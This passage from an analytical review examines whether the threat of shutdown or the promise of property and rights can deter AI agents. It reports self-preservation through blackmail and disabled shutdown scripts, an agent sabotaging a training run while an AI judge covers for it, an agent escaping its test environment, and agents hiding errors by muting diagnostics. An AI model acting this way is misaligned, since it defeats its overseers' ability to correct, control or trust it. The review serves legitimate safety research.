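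Real choices usually affect only the chances of stopping early or late. Thornley argues that a competent agent will not give up anything to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. It will therefore compare its options separately for each length of time it might run. In the following example, the agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown takes one paperclip's worth of effort.

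| Option | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90 per cent chance) | 3 (10 per cent chance) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10 per cent chance) | 2 (90 per cent chance) |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, because it would then expect 1.8 paperclips instead of 1.2. Thornley's neutral agent allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip whether it stops early or late. It behaves as though it were certain that it could not affect when it stops. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave roughly like this in small simulated worlds. A neutral agent could still block shutdown by accident, for example by building its factory on top of the shutdown button, so Thornley recommends having several ways to switch the agent off.

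### How neutrality removes a deterrent

An agent that will not give anything up to avoid shutdown will not behave well to avoid it either. Thornley gives an example in which an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 honestly, with a 1 per cent chance that people then shut it down, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance of shutdown. If it stays on, it will add another $100. Honest work therefore adds $100 on average and theft only $3. But the neutral agent steals, even if it knows that this will probably lead to shutdown, because theft yields more both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it stays on ($102 rather than $101).

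Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: the authorities will either jail you or not, and either way you would rather have kept the money. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar objection by pointing out that such reasoning goes wrong only if you prefer being free and poorer to being jailed and richer. The neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one. This is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but the result affects the user, who would much rather have the $100.

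Thornley accepts that this recklessness is a drawback, but thinks it is limited because people can shut the agent down and retrain it. For instance, they could make it count the theft itself as a loss of $2. Stealing would then be worth less than working for either length of life, so the agent would work. This is a reasonable answer if the agent's first mistake is a small theft, but if its first mistake is crashing a passenger plane, retraining comes too late to save the people on board.

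Neutrality removes only the threat of shutdown, so people could still threaten other things the agent values. It might also leave shared fate partly intact. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a neutral robot can still try to avoid being hit by a car. Suppose the robot will receive the signal after four steps whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has an even chance of completing four units of work or none, an average of two. It will wait one step for the traffic to clear, because it can then complete three.

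An autopilot that does not value its own continuation might still avoid a crash, since a wrecked aircraft does no more work. But that reason would apply only if its goals extended beyond the flight, and even then, software with copies on hundreds of other aircraft would lose very little in one crash.

### Agents that seek shutdown

Martin and colleagues suggested that an agent that seeks its own end could be useful because it might destroy itself once it was able to, before it could threaten people. They added that such an agent would also be a safety risk. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) raises the more basic problem that an agent that shuts down as soon as it can is fairly safe but does no useful work.

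In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an agent the single final goal of being shut down, and then making shutdown hard to reach. Its designers might lock the off button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and the agent would complete tasks for them in exchange for access. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using that skill against people.

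Goldstein and Robinson see three benefits. Shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing. The lock also works as a tripwire, because a dangerous ability leads the agent to disable itself even if nobody has noticed the danger. Finally, the agent has little reason to keep gathering resources, since it can't do anything more once it has shut down. An agent that has to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can never be quite sure that it has succeeded, so it may go on counting them or making spares.

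Soares and colleagues raise the main objection, which is that an agent that wants to be switched off may do harm on purpose, because people switch off systems that behave badly. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make bad behaviour a poor route to shutdown. For example, if an agent that should draw cute animals starts drawing disturbing ones, its operators could cut its computing power until it can barely run, and leave it there. The agent could then do nothing to hasten its shutdown, and would have reached it sooner by doing its job.

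This reply is plausible for disturbing pictures, but it assumes that the operators get another try, which they may not if the agent's first attempt to alarm them kills people. It also requires the agent to believe that they would leave it running after something terrible, when their natural response would be to switch it off for good.

Goldstein and Robinson also mention an agent that might destroy itself together with a large number of people, for example if it had access to a bomb. If it regarded every copy of itself as part of itself, it might try to destroy far more. The agent need not want to hurt anyone, since the deaths would be a side effect of how it reached its goal. Preventing them would depend on what weapons or machines people had given it. Such an agent would be particularly dangerous in a cockpit, because crashing the aircraft might be the quickest way to shut itself down.

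### How far the comparison with people goes

Martin and colleagues call their death-seeking agent "suicidal", but it has little in common with a suicidal person, who is usually ill and in distress. The agent in the example ends itself because zero is more than −2. That calculation does not require distress, and it can be correct and take every option into account. Whether some artificial system could suffer is a separate question.

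A suicidal person and a program that does not value its own continuation call for different responses. Treating the person is good for them whether or not anyone else was ever in danger. Making the program value its continuation would not cure it of anything, and might give it a reason to resist correction. Indifference to survival is a warning sign in a pilot because people normally want to live, but in a program it may be what the designers intended.

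But designers do not fully control what a program comes to value. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an agent trained to press a shutdown button might come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and disable the shutdown so that it could keep pressing.

### Whether indifference to oneself means indifference to others

An agent that is indifferent to its own end may still care about the survival of others. A rescuer who goes back into a burning building puts a stranger's life ahead of his own. Nick Leeson cared a good deal about his own future, but that didn't stop him from ruining his bank.

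With harm to others included in the deterrence condition, an agent refrains from a harmful act when

p × v(S) + w × H > g

where H is the harm to other people and w is the weight the agent gives it. If the agent is indifferent to shutdown, v(S) is zero and only w × H can outweigh the gain. Thornley's thief had no such concern, so a gain of $1 was enough. Once the agent counted the theft as a loss of $2, it stopped stealing, although the threat of shutdown still meant nothing to it.

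The same concern might not stop an agent that seeks shutdown from stealing. Suppose it values shutdown at 2, so that v(S) is −2, and theft makes shutdown 98 percentage points more likely. The left side of the condition is then −1.96 + 2, or 0.04, which is less than the gain of 1, so the agent steals. An agent that seeks shutdown must care more about other people than an agent indifferent to shutdown does in order to be equally safe.

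By contrast, an agent that valued continuing at 100 and cared nothing for anyone else would be honest as long as it thought that stealing made shutdown much more likely. It would start stealing once it put the extra risk below 1 per cent, so people could trust such an insider only while they were watching it.

Whether an agent that is indifferent to its own continuation is safe depends on what else it values. An agent that cared only about paperclips might let people switch it off at any time but still do great damage before they did. One that cared about human welfare would have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that it would also take an urgent request to stop as evidence that something was wrong.

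An agent that is indifferent to its own continuation can't be behaving well out of fear of shutdown, so its good conduct may be better evidence of its other values. But it may still have a reason to pretend, because, as Omohundro points out, most goals give an agent a reason to stop people from changing them.

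## Whether AI systems should be given something to lose

Designers who make an AI agent indifferent to shutdown cannot use the threat of shutdown to deter it. They could instead give the agent something it wants to keep, such as property, so that the fear of losing it restrains the agent as the fear of losing a career restrains most traders. Critics think this would mainly teach AI systems to hide things. Supporters think some AI systems will have reasons to hide things and resist people anyway, and that having property to lose would give them a reason to stop.

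### Accountability asymmetry

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues against relying on stakes. A bad decision can damage a human operator's future, but when an AI system makes one, the consequences fall on the people and organisations responsible for the system. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could loosen a numerical tolerance or remove the diagnostic that shows the result is physically wrong. Either change would let the simulation finish and hide the error. A scientist tempted to do the same knows that it could damage his career. The agent may predict the effects of the shortcut just as well, but it has no career to protect. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, which may prevent the next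 mistake but did not deter this one.

One could reply that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and that regulating the manufacturer and the airline seems to work. DeBardeleben largely accepts this, but points out that a firm's liability cannot by itself stop an agent from muting a diagnostic in the middle of the night. The firm has to turn its liability into controls that operate before the agent acts. The main one is that the process proposing an action should never be its only reviewer. For example, one program might draft a change, a second with different information might criticise it, and a third might hold sensitive changes until someone approves them.

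Using one AI model to check another is a form of separation of duties, but if the models are similar, it may be little better than having Leeson check his own trades. DeBardeleben describes simulations that the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

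DeBardeleben considers whether future systems could have a lasting interest in continuing to run, so that penalties would deter them. This is possible in principle, but such a system might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority. Punishment would work only if people could impose it reliably without giving the system new reasons to evade them. Kolt (2025) raises a related doubt in *Governing AI Agents*, drawing on the economics of delegation. Employers usually manage the people who act for them through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt thinks these tools might not work on AI agents, which act very fast, on a huge scale and for reasons nobody can interpret.

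### The prisoner's dilemma between people and AI systems

The most developed case for giving AI systems a stake is *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026). They consider AI systems that have goals people do not share, can plan strategically, and might win a conflict but could also lose. The law treats such a system as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and has good reason to if a better-behaved replacement is available.

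They model the result as a game in which people and the AI each either attack or ignore the other. Attacks by people include switching the AI off or retraining it, while an attack by the AI means permanently disempowering people.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

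If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore the better choice for each side, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had ignored each other.

Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can. Salib and Goldstein cite Stigler on marginal deterrence to make this point. The AI is like a trader who will be ruined if anyone finds his hidden loss, though the AI may have done nothing wrong.

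This argument depends on the AI minding whether it is switched off or retrained. An AI without that preference would gain little by attacking, so the argument is best read as a plan for cases where designers have tried and failed to build a corrigible system.

### Why a right not to be deleted may not be enough

The simplest stake would be a legal right not to be deleted. In the game, this means people who exploit an AI that does not fight back must leave it with something. Salib and Goldstein suppose that the AI then gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone.

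This peace is fragile. Let T be the total that one side can take if the other does not resist, and x the part that people leave to the AI. The AI obeys only if x is more than 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement only if T − x is more than 3,000, so both conditions can hold only if T is more than 4,000. A bargain is possible when T is 5,000, but Salib and Goldstein show that none is possible at 3,999.

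The AI would also have little reason to believe the promise. Everything it gains from such a right comes at people's expense, so it would expect them to take the right back once that became convenient.

### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. A court could enforce this contract, but it could not enforce an agreement not to destroy humanity, because a breach might leave no court to hear the case.

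In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But trade can continue unless one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which makes peace the better choice.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0; people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The AI now has all its future trade to lose. Property also allows penalties smaller than deletion. A court could fine an AI in proportion to the breach, or bar it from a line of business as it might bar a crooked lawyer. That restores marginal deterrence, which the threat of deletion alone can't provide.

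Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect on people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This may not carry over to AI systems, because both groups in such studies had to go on living next to each other.

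The model itself is less reassuring than it first looks, for two reasons. The first is that mutual attack remains stable: if the AI expects people to attack, it should attack too. Suppose it thinks there is a chance q that people will trade, and that peaceful trade is worth V in all. Trading is then worth qV to it, and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so it should trade only if

q × (V − 4,000) > 1,000

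If V is 5,001, the AI must be almost certain that people will trade. If V is 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, it must think peace is more likely than not. If V is 20,000, a 7 per cent chance of peace is enough. Salib and Goldstein know that peace is not the only stable outcome, and suggest granting rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to show that people intend to trade.

The other difficulty is that trade may not last. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required. This is true only of mild discounting. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance after each trade that no more will follow, trade is worth an expected 3,000, and allowing more rounds cannot raise that to 5,000. For trade to be worth more than 5,000 in this model, the chance has to be below 1 in 1,667. These figures are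 only illustrative, but in general a stake in the future deters only an agent that expects the future to be long and profitable.

### Whether people would still have anything to sell

Long-term trade with AI systems requires people to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the idea that even someone who is better at everything gains by specialising. Suppose an AI can use an hour to do €1,000 worth of research or to maintain ten servers, while a person can maintain one server an hour and do no useful research. Although the AI is ten times faster at maintenance, each server it maintains takes time it could use to do €100 worth of research, so it gains by paying a person anything less than €100 per server.

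They admit that this could stop being true. If people need energy or land that the AI could put to better use, it may lose more by keeping them alive than it gains from their work. An AI with no real limits on its time or computing power would not need to trade. One that could win a war with few losses would have little to deter it from fighting.

Rights could even help an AI reach that point, because it could save its earnings and buy more computing power or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, with severe penalties for breaches, even those that have not yet harmed anyone. An AI might have to keep records for regulators, and the law might forbid it to improve its own abilities without human oversight.

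But as Shavell described, a fine can take no more than the offender owns. The threat of losing all its property deters an AI from cheating a customer. It doesn't deter an AI from causing a catastrophe that would leave no court to collect the fine, so only the loss of future trade would count against that plan. Property is therefore a better safeguard against small frauds by AIs than against the disasters that worry Salib and Goldstein most.

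### Whom a sanction would reach

An AI system may be able to let a copy of itself take the punishment while it carries on operating, which a human trader cannot do. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, nothing deters Betty, so the law should punish Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty stays free, so the law must punish both.

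Arbel and colleagues conclude that a sanction has to fall on whatever holds the goals, which could be a model, a single conversation or a group of cooperating programs. Nobody knows how to tell which it is by inspection. To avoid the question, Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own money and computing power, and could act only through a secure digital certificate. The programs in charge would have good reason to share control only with programs that had the same goals. If they chose badly, the company would waste its assets and fail. Over time, each surviving company should behave like one agent with one set of aims, and a court could fine it.

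The theory does not require AI systems to fear anything, because a program without computing power cannot pursue any goal. This dependence on computing power would also make copying less useful as an escape. Arbel and colleagues compare stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, to DNA in a test tube, because they do nothing until someone pays to run them.

This is an ingenious answer, but the sorting depends on companies failing, and some failures may hurt people before the company runs out of money. An algorithmic corporation with few assets would also have little to lose. The proposal lets courts pursue the owners of a company with too little capital, which again relies on deterring human beings. Two of its three authors wrote the case for AI rights, so it extends their view rather than independently supporting it.

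In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) avoid an all-or-nothing choice between person and property by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. An AI could then be subject to sanctions without having a vote. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship in harbour and sell it to pay the victims, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

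Arresting a ship compensates victims and may persuade its owner to appear in court. Neither effect depends on the ship fearing arrest, so a similar sanction would work just as well on an AI that did not care what happened to it. The comparison therefore supports making AI systems subject to sanctions, but not making them want to avoid sanctions.

### Tests of threats and payments

In *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested whether threats or rewards in a prompt affect language models. They gave five models 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 questions from a second test, asking each question 25 times. Some prompts offered a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, and others threatened to shut the model down or kick a puppy. In general, neither threats nor tips significantly changed how many questions the models got right, although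 they made the models much more accurate on some questions and much less accurate on others.

This is good evidence against the popular trick of offering models tips or threatening them to get better answers, but it is weak evidence about deterrence. The researchers measured accuracy, and a model that does not know the answer cannot learn it by trying to avoid punishment. The models also could not receive a tip, so the offer gave them no real stake.

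*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, reports tests in which 16 models controlled a fictional company's e-mail. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Some models used blackmail even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal, which looks like self-preservation. But in another scenario, some models leaked secrets because the company's plans conflicted with their goal, even though nobody was threatening to replace them.

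The blackmail result fits DeBardeleben's warning that a system with something to lose may do harm to keep it. Good behaviour would not have saved the model, so the result also fits Salib and Goldstein's opposing claim that an AI has no reason to behave well if it expects people to switch it off either way. The scenario was also artificial and left the model few other options. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in about 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test.

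### Self-preservation or finishing the task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a US non-profit, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they report that several models sometimes disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish, and did so up to 97 per cent of the time in some versions of the experiment. Some disabled it even when told not to interfere.

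Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were merely confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told them plainly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. Schlatter and colleagues also found that clearer instructions affected the resistance, as did wording that evoked self-preservation. On this evidence, pursuit of the task explains most of the resistance, and something like self-preservation may add to it.

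A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task has nothing to lose from being shut down once the task is done. If the task will be finished by next week, threatening to switch the model off then would give it little reason to behave today.

An incident in July 2026 also looks more like pursuit of a task. DeBardeleben recounts how an agent whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days. As far as anyone can tell, it was still looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks and had made it less likely to refuse them, so the main failure was in containment.

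Direct evidence on sanctions is scarce. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a simulated society entirely from agents running on Grok. Sanctions did not change the main offender's behaviour, but its profile had prompted it to cause conflict. Arbel and colleagues expect capable agents to respond to sanctions, since such agents already change their plans when a tool fails or a method becomes too expensive. They have put a simulation online in which sceptics can vary the legal penalties and see how language models respond. An agent that treats a fine as one more cost will respond to it, but may do so by looking for a cheaper way to avoid the fine.

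### Which insider each proposal resembles

DeBardeleben's agent resembles an insider with nothing to lose. It is more like the thief in Thornley's example, who steals because the threat of shutdown is no deterrent, than the Germanwings co-pilot, who was ill and had once cared a great deal about his career. The remedy is a set of checks that work whatever the insider wants, which Barings lacked.

The AI that Salib and Goldstein want to give rights to is more like Leeson at the end of 1994, when stopping would no longer have saved him. Rights would give it a future to protect. But Leeson still had one in 1992, and he opened the secret account anyway. Pilots who hide an illness to keep their licences also have a future to protect.

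An AI that discovered a dangerous flaw in itself would face much the same choice as those pilots, and might keep quiet to protect its property. The severe penalties that Salib and Goldstein favour would do little to prevent this if the AI expected regulators to miss the flaw. Lenient treatment of AI systems that report their own faults would probably do more, and is compatible with the case for AI rights.

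The comparison with people fails in several ways. A fined trader remembers the fine, but many AI systems start each task with no memory of the last one unless someone has built a memory for them. Leeson was one person who could be imprisoned, whereas an AI can run as many copies, which makes it unclear which to punish. Retraining also has no good human equivalent, because it can change what an agent wants instead of giving it a reason to act against what it wants. This last difference favours DeBardeleben's position, since correcting an AI's goals, while people still can, is usually safer than bargaining with it over them. Giving an AI property rights looks more attractive once people can no longer correct its goals, but by then it may also be strong enough to do without trade.

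### An experiment that could separate the two sides

Researchers could test the dispute on agents that run for weeks and remember what has happened to them. Agents in the first group would have no computing time to spend on a goal of their own. Those in the second would each have a budget of computing time for such a goal, and would lose it if caught breaking a rule. Those in the third would have the same budget but expect to lose it on a fixed date however they behaved, like the AI in the first payoff table. Within each group, the researchers would vary the chance of getting caught and let the agents report their own mistakes.

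If Salib and Goldstein are right, the second group should break the fewest rules, and the third should behave no better than the first. If DeBardeleben's concern is justified, the second group should also hide more of its mistakes, especially when detection is unlikely. Both could be true, so the researchers would have to count rule violations and hidden mistakes separately. A version of the experiment in which agents could copy themselves would show whether a penalty on one copy restrains the others.

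Unlike studies of airliner crashes, this one could be large enough to give a clear answer. With about 700 runs in each group, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in concealment from 10 to 15 per cent. The researchers would need to use several models and avoid prompts that tell an agent to cause trouble. They would also have to make the stake believable, since a model may behave well just because the situation looks like a test.
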